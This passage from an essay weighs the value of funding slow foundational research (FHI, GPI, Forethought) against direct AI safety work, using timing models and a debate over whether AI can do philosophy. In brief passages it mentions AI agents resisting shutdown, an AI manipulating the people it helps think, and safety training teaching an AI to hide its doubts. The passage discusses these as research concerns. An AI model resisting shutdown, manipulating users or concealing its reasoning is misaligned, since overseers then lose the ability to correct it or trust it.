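One former member doubted that anyone could copy FHI from a template, because it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. If so, a donor can't create another FHI with money alone. Forethought may be the closest test of this, because it has former staff from the same circle and no host university to come into conflict with.

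Sandberg worked for 18 years at the institute he describes, and he doesn't compare it with others. Many other groups may have hired eccentrics and avoided meetings without producing anything of note.

### How much a track record can show

People remember the ideas that worked. Sandberg's history is more useful than most such accounts because it also covers subjects that led to less:

| Subject at FHI | What became of it |
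|---|---|
| AI governance | grew into an international field with its own institutes |
| Existential risk | spread to other institutes, and Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book at the United Nations as prime minister |
| Technical AI safety | FHI helped to establish it as a credible field |
| Uploading human brains to computers | still a small specialism, though growing |
| Ethics of human enhancement | the academic debate settled into fixed positions and FHI moved on |
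| Systemic risk in insurance | produced a scoring system in 2015, then passed to another Oxford group |

Judging research by its successes can greatly exaggerate the average return. If a donor pays for 20 research programmes at $5 million each, and only one does any good, worth $200 million, that programme returns 40 times its cost but the 20 together return only twice theirs. Someone deciding whether to pay for a 21st programme needs the average, which nobody has calculated for FHI or GPI.

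It is also unclear what would have happened without them. Sandberg acknowledges that FHI was often not the only group working early on a topic, and that its outside associates did most of the work of building the field on many topics. The Yale group on AI politics predates FHI's governance programme. Governments would surely have taken up AI policy after ChatGPT anyway, though perhaps with fewer trained people to call on.

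The same doubt applies to individual researchers. According to Ough, Jan Leike spent time at FHI and later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars helped create a test of AI truthfulness that major developers still use. FHI can reasonably claim more credit for the test than for Leike's later work, since Leike might well have done that work without having been at FHI.

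A lack of evidence that foundational research succeeded is also only weak evidence that it failed, because its influence can take years to appear. Bostrom started the book that became *Superintelligence* 16 years before the EU's code appeared, while most of GPI's papers on fanaticism are less than five years old. In 2013, a fair observer could have dismissed *Racing to the Precipice* as a mathematical curiosity.

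Foundational research may not stay as productive as it was early on, because the first dozen people in an empty field can take the most important questions. Dafoe could define a field in a single document in 2018, but someone who joins it now has to find a question that many other researchers have missed.

### Whether early bets still compound

In his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger argues that "early bets compound", meaning that small early grants can have much larger effects years later. Coefficient's first AI safety grants felt highly speculative and gave grantees a lot of freedom to explore. Some of the most important grantees did not look promising at first.

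This success could be an argument for funding questions that few others support today. AI safety now has so much money that it no longer resembles the field Coefficient entered in 2015. The nearest current equivalent might be research on whether AI systems have interests, or on how people should govern themselves after AGI.

Berger's own examples fit that conclusion only partly. In two of them, the training programme MATS and the campaign to build more housing in American cities, Coefficient's early money paid for training and advocacy. Many academics already believed that zoning raised housing prices, but hardly anyone was organising to change it. These examples are stronger evidence for backing the first people to act on an idea than for looking for new ideas.

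The examples are also successes chosen in hindsight, and neglect did not cause their success. AI governance became valuable because AI advanced, which FHI could anticipate but did not cause. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, recalls that ten years ago the most impressive AI systems were more or less toys, and the question was whether progress would continue. Uploading human brains was just as neglected, and FHI wrote an influential roadmap for it, but the technology has not arrived.

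A better test for a neglected question is whether some plausible event would make many people need the answer. The public may soon demand to know whether AI systems can suffer, and answering that would require research on digital minds. Many people would also need Thornley's work if AI agents began to resist shutdown. It is harder to think of an event that would make governments need a theory of infinite ethics, so that research has to be justified as a way to improve the judgement of a few large donors.

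Compounding also takes time. An organisation that grows by 50% a year is about 58 times its original size after ten years, but only 3.4 times after three. Berger opens his argument with the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider's remark that people underestimate what they can do in five or ten years, and wonders in a footnote how true this will remain as AI speeds up.

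## What theory says about research when time may be short

A funder who comes to expect transformative AI sooner has a reason to move money from foundational research to technical and policy work, even if they value foundational research as much as before. Two researchers at FHI worked out much of the reasoning about ten years before the institute closed. But their arguments count against all slow research, so quick philosophy can be a better choice than slow engineering. Some people add that philosophy can wait because future AI will do it better. That depends largely on whether anyone could tell good philosophy written by AI from bad, since a computer can't check philosophy the way it can check a mathematical proof.

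### Why direct work comes late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on protecting humanity's future does the most good. His case for waiting is that people are "nearsighted" about time, so the same work would be better aimed if done later. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn afterwards that another risk was more important, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

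Other kinds of work gain from an early start:

- Course setting means finding out whether people are heading in the wrong direction and turning them round.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains in skill, influence or efficiency.
- Growth brings in more money or people. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

Ord was less sure that "serial depth" was a reason to start early. Some research has stages that must be done in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. But the business examples he knew of needed a head start of only a couple of years.

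He thought it quite plausible that research done in 2014 on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades: first to build the movement and set its direction, then to gather flexible resources, and finally to do specialist technical work.

Macrostrategy and global priorities research are mostly course setting. A funder who followed Ord's advice would therefore have started with a lot of foundational research and moved towards direct work, without changing its mind about the value of either. Based on an FHI survey of experts, Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Even on that assumption, between a third and a half of the time had passed by 2026. Funders who now expect transformative AI within a few years should have moved even further towards direct work.

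Ord allowed some exceptions. Early research on a specific risk can show whether the risk is real, and can make the subject respectable enough for other academics to take up. A commenter added that doing interesting research is a better way to attract researchers than talking about doing it, which attracts people who like to talk about research. AI governance grew roughly this way, starting with a few people at FHI who wrote about a subject that others ignored.

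### Betting on an early arrival

A year later, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that Ord's reasoning leaves out an important point, that nobody knows when the deadline is. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years.

He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within several powers of ten. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of *x*, the total work people do before they need the solution, so an extra unit of work raises that chance in proportion to 1/*x*. An extra $1 million does ten times as much good on top of $10 million as on top of $100 million. If AI comes early, people will have had less time to work on the problem, so each contribution counts for more.

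His model of the direct value of work multiplies three ratios:

value of early-focused work ÷ value of late-focused work = (*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

The subscripts *s* and *l* stand for AI arriving soon and later. The variable *p* is the probability of each, *n* is how well people can aim their work today, and *r* is the total work that each problem will eventually receive. The median estimates from a few FHI researchers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at an early arrival looked about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one, even though an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

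Cotton-Barratt also built a model in which work now attracts more work later. It replaces the last two ratios with the ratio of past work on the two problems, for which the median estimate was 3. The result is 0.66, so work aimed at a late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at an early one. He thought the truth lay between the models, and that together they weakly suggested giving more attention to early arrival.

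"Weakly" is the right word, because the five estimates of *r*ₗ/*r*ₛ ran from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the direct-value model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The result also depends heavily on the logarithm, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged.

His "soon" period ends in 2035. If a funder now considers arrival by then as likely as arrival later, and leaves the other medians unchanged, the direct-value model gives 15 and the growth model gives 3, so both favour work aimed at an early arrival. The other medians have surely changed too, because funders now spend far more on preparing for an early arrival than they did in 2015. But only a large change would reverse both results.

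A later model, Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also supports haste, concluding that donors should probably be spending more now. It dates from the funding boom before FTX collapsed and counts the FTX Foundation among the main funders, so its assumptions about the available money are out of date.

Cotton-Barratt suggested that researchers preparing for AI to arrive early make assumptions about what it will be like, so that they at least solve the problem for some cases. They may not have time to finish a more comprehensive approach, so his advice counts against foundational research that seeks one.

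### What a deadline does to slow research

A closer deadline counts against slow research. If the decisions a piece of research could influence become fixed at a constant yearly rate *h*, and the research takes *L* years to matter, the chance that it arrives in time is e^(−*hL*), which falls exponentially as either *h* or *L* rises.

| Years before the research matters | Chance of being in time, *h* = 0.1 | Chance of being in time, *h* = 0.3 |
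|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 55% |
| 5 | 61% | 22% |
| 10 | 37% | 5% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.2% |

Decisions stay open for an average of ten years if the rate *h* is 0.1, and a little over three years if it is 0.3. To be worth choosing over a two-year project, a ten-year project should be 2.2 times as useful at the lower rate and 11 times as useful at the higher one.

The formula does not include the subject of the research. GPI's approach was slow because it trained young academics and published in journals. Forethought asks some of the same questions and posts its answers within months. Some policy work is also slow. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. A treaty campaign that needs eight years is less likely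 to finish in time than a philosophy paper that needs one.

This fits the recent record better than a general loss of interest in foundational questions does. Coefficient Giving still wanted macrostrategy researchers if they worked quickly, and most of the programmes that disappeared had trained academics.

Assuming a constant, known rate is crude. The most important correction is to allow for uncertainty about the rate, which strengthens the case for slow research. Suppose a funder thinks *h* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The ten-year project's chance of finishing in time is the average of 37% and 5%, or 21%. Using the average rate of 0.2 would give only 14%. A funder who plans around a single best guess will therefore underfund slow projects, because they are useful mainly if there turns out to be plenty of time.

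The decisions also won't all be made at the same time. Research on how to divide resources in space may still be useful after it is too late to change how companies train their first very capable models. Each question has its own *h*, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive isn't enough to determine it.

People can also change *h*. If AI policy work slowed the transition enough to lower *h* from 0.3 to 0.1, the ten-year project would be about seven times as likely to finish in time. A donor who cares about slow foundational research might do more for it by funding such policy work than by funding another philosopher.

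### How to infer value from a budget

The logarithm in Cotton-Barratt's model can also be used to infer a funder's priorities from its spending. Suppose that spending *x* on an area does *w* × ln(*x*) good, where *w* is the weight the funder places on the area. The last dollar spent there adds *w*/*x*. The best division of a fixed budget makes *w*/*x* equal across areas, because otherwise the funder could do more good by moving a dollar from one area to another. Each area's share of the budget therefore equals its share of the total weight. A funder with $100 million that places 10% of the weight on foundational research should spend $10 million on it.

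Suppose a funder keeps its foundational budget flat while its technical safety budget grows 3.4-fold, as Coefficient's did in 2025. The weight on foundational research relative to technical safety must then have fallen to about 29% of what it was.

But that conclusion applies only to the ratio between foundational and technical safety funding. Some funders set a standard for how much good the last dollar must do and fund everything that meets it, rather than dividing a fixed sum. If such a funder keeps its foundational budget flat, it gives foundational research the same weight as before, and the ratio has changed only because it values technical safety more. A donor with a large fortune still to give away can behave like this, at least for a while.

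Budget shares are an even less reliable guide to a funder's opinion of a field if the field can't absorb the money. A funder with $200 million might give foundational research 10% of the weight, and so want to spend $20 million on it, but find only $6 million of good projects. Foundational research then gets 3% of the budget. If the budget doubles, it still gets $6 million, which is now 1.5%. An outsider would wrongly conclude that the funder valued the field half as much as before.

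Scarce staff time also distorts grant records, because a funder has to compare the good done per hour of a grantmaker's work as well as per dollar. For example, a $3 million grant to a philosophy institute and a $70 million grant to a safety lab might each take a month to assess. Even if the institute does ten times as much good with each dollar, its grant achieves less than half as much as the lab's. A sensible grantmaker with one month free would choose the lab, and the records would show no grant for philosophy.

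There is better evidence for a shortage of staff time than for a shortage of good researchers. Coefficient names staff time as the main limit, while Forethought expected to find more good researchers than it could afford. Neither shortage would easily explain a refusal to renew an institute's funding when the funder already knew it well, if that is what happened to GPI.

### The case for more foundational work near the end

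Ord's argument for early course setting is a weaker reason to stop foundational research than it seems. The value of steering depends on how much work remains to be steered, which can stay high until very late if spending is growing fast. If spending doubles every year until the decisions are fixed, seven-eighths of all the money has yet to be spent with three years to go. Finding out that the money is going to the wrong place would then be worth almost as much as it ever was. A study that improved the use of $1 billion by 1% would be worth $10 million, more than most foundational projects cost.

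Funders commit money before grantees spend it. Some of Coefficient's recent grants cover two or three years, so if research arrives a year from now, the following year's budget may already be committed. Large organisations with staff and a reputation for one kind of work are also harder to redirect than a field of a dozen people.

Another argument is that more now depends on each decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and note that the last significant one has gone almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem than in 2014, when someone thinking about the rights of AI systems had to imagine the systems. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he chose his present work partly because he saw how much the early foundational research on misaligned AI had achieved.

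Higher stakes don't make up for a slow project's lower chance of finishing in time, though. Suppose that the approach of transformative AI triples both the value of a good answer, from one unit to three, and the rate at which decisions close, from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. A ten-year project's chance of finishing before the decision closes falls from 37% to 5%, so its expected value falls from 0.37 to 0.15. A two-year project's expected value doubles, from 0.82 to 1.65.

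Growth in technical safety spending could also favor foundational research, but only if it increases the total work done before the deadline, which is Cotton-Barratt's *x*. If the weight on technical safety stays the same and spending grows 3.4-fold with the same deadline, the next dollar does only 29% as much good as before, and foundational research becomes the better use of money. A closer deadline, however, reduces *x*. A field that expects to spend $150 million a year for 20 years will spend $3 billion. If it instead expects to spend $500 million a year for five years, it will spend only $2.5 billion, so an extra dollar does slightly more good than before, even though the annual budget has more than tripled. Funders who have both increased their budgets and shortened their timelines may not have reached diminishing returns.

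### Leaving the questions to later AI

Deadlines would matter much less if AI could answer the foundational questions after it arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe and dispute the view that these questions can therefore wait. On this view, a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other questions irrelevant, while an aligned one could answer them, so people should work only on alignment now.

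They accept the reasoning in some cases. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today achieves little, because AI will soon find far more. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later. But they object that other problems either arrive before AI can solve them or depend on opportunities that close early. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and the superintelligence that came later would then belong to them.

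In one of their examples, an opportunity closes even though people still have time to think. Before anyone knows who will win a race to superintelligence, the United States and China could both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree to share. Once one of them has won, the winner has no reason to sign. So someone has to work out, before the race is won, what a fair and workable bargain would look like.

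By this test, much of Forethought's research can't wait, including its work on power concentration, space governance and the treatment of digital minds. Most of GPI's work on infinite worlds probably can wait, because no government will have to settle infinite ethics before it has advanced AI to consult. Questions about the discount rate and the critical level fall in between, because donors already rely on some answer to them whenever they choose between helping people now and protecting people later.

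### Mathematics has a checker and philosophy doesn't

Recent results in mathematics may lead people to assume that AI will soon be excellent at philosophy. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the amateur mathematician Liam Price typed a problem left by Paul Erdős into GPT-5.4 Pro, with no other information, and got a solution. OpenAI's AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is even more famous.

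Some AI systems now write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. ZURB's *Astra proved a 1999 math problem in Lean* explains that people therefore don't have to take a company's word that a proof is correct. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the claim was discredited within days, after Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of those problems, looked at the details. The proofs from OpenAI's Astra in August 2026 were written in Lean, so a computer could check them.

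Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about this problem for years, described philosophy as the opposite of mathematics in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). A proof can end a mathematical debate, but a philosophical debate may have no fixed number of rounds. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that can keep revising its answer, so it may already have printed the right one without anyone being able to tell that it is final. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) claims that credible disagreement on every significant philosophical subject has lasted for millennia and that supposedly refuted theories keep coming back.

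The proof assistant Lean could confirm that the trades in Beckstead and Thomas's paradox lead to fanaticism. But a funder would want to know which of the trades to reject, and Lean can't determine that.

The lack of a checker makes it harder to train AI to do philosophy, as well as harder to trust the results. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators did badly. Hands were fixable because anyone can spot a sixth finger and developers can always take more photographs. Philosophy is harder because good examples are scarce in the training data, nobody can quickly produce more, and people disagree about which ones are good. Dai later noted that AI-drawn hands had improved a lot, as one would expect with such easy feedback.

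A commenter replied that people would notice if AI was bad at philosophy and wouldn't hand it important decisions, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that got its sums wrong. Dai answered that people may not be able to resist a bad argument from an AI trained to persuade, and that some mistakes, such as locking in the values of one religion or ideology, can't be undone. The comparison with mathematicians also assumes that people can check philosophy as they check sums, which is the point in dispute.

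*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out the Oxford logician's view that philosophy is one science among many and advances through small contributions by thousands of people. If so, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. But the post considers it more likely that Dai is right and philosophy is special. Dai asks why, if philosophy is an ordinary science, people have formal accounts of mathematical and scientific reasoning but nothing similar for philosophical reasoning.

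### Plans for getting philosophy out of AI

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that evolution never selected for finding philosophical truths, but general intelligence still let people discover some, such as that logical positivism is false. He rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates.

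He describes two plans. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, which produces systems slightly better than the graders. Those systems grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each grader can recognise philosophy that is better than its own. In the other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train many systems with different rules for forming beliefs, see which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then trust those rules on philosophy.

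Both plans could fail without anyone noticing. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. If so, the ladder would produce increasingly skilful defenders of its starting view. Rules that do well at forecasting may reward fitting data, and there are no data on how good a life must be to be worth creating. Moorhouse, who interviewed the blogger for Forethought, doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the ladder requires. Bentham's Bulldog concedes most of this and suggests trusting AI mainly where very different methods agree.

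The ladder also needs good human philosophers on its lowest rung, to write the first tests and grade the first answers before AI is better at philosophy than people are. So even a funder who intends to leave philosophy to AI has a reason to pay some philosophers now, though for different work from GPI's.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith makes a more relaxed case for waiting. He agrees that a good future probably requires right answers about consciousness, ethics and decision theory, but argues that nobody needs them yet, because people have always had to act without knowing everything that lies ahead. He expects advanced AI to be capable of good philosophy eventually. His main worry is whether it will reason in ways people would endorse, since ethical views can't be corrected by checking them against outcomes, as forecasts can.

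He makes an exception for manipulation. People will want AI's help with the remaining philosophical problems, and an AI that helps them think is well placed to manipulate them. It needs a sound idea of what counts as manipulation before they rely on it, including in cases too complicated for people to follow. This question can't be left to AI, because whether it is safe to leave anything to AI depends on the answer.

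In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that a philosophically careful AI should be unsure whether serving human wishes is right, because there might be an objective morality that conflicts with them. Safety training that rewards firm loyalty could teach the AI to avoid that line of thought or hide its doubts. One reply is that developers could use one system for philosophy and another for following instructions. Nobody seems to have shown that this separation would hold, but researchers could test it.

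If Dai is right about the difficulty, however, human philosophers have little hope of solving the problem first. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai guesses that understanding how philosophy itself works may take at least several decades. If *L* is 20 years and *h* is 0.3, the chance of finishing in time is about 1 in 400, which helps explain why Dai wants a long pause in AI development. Without a pause, Dai thinks philosophers who want to help would probably do better to explain the open problems to AI researchers and decision-makers than to work on the problems directly. Such an explanation might take six months, and at the same rate the chance of finishing it in time would be 86%.
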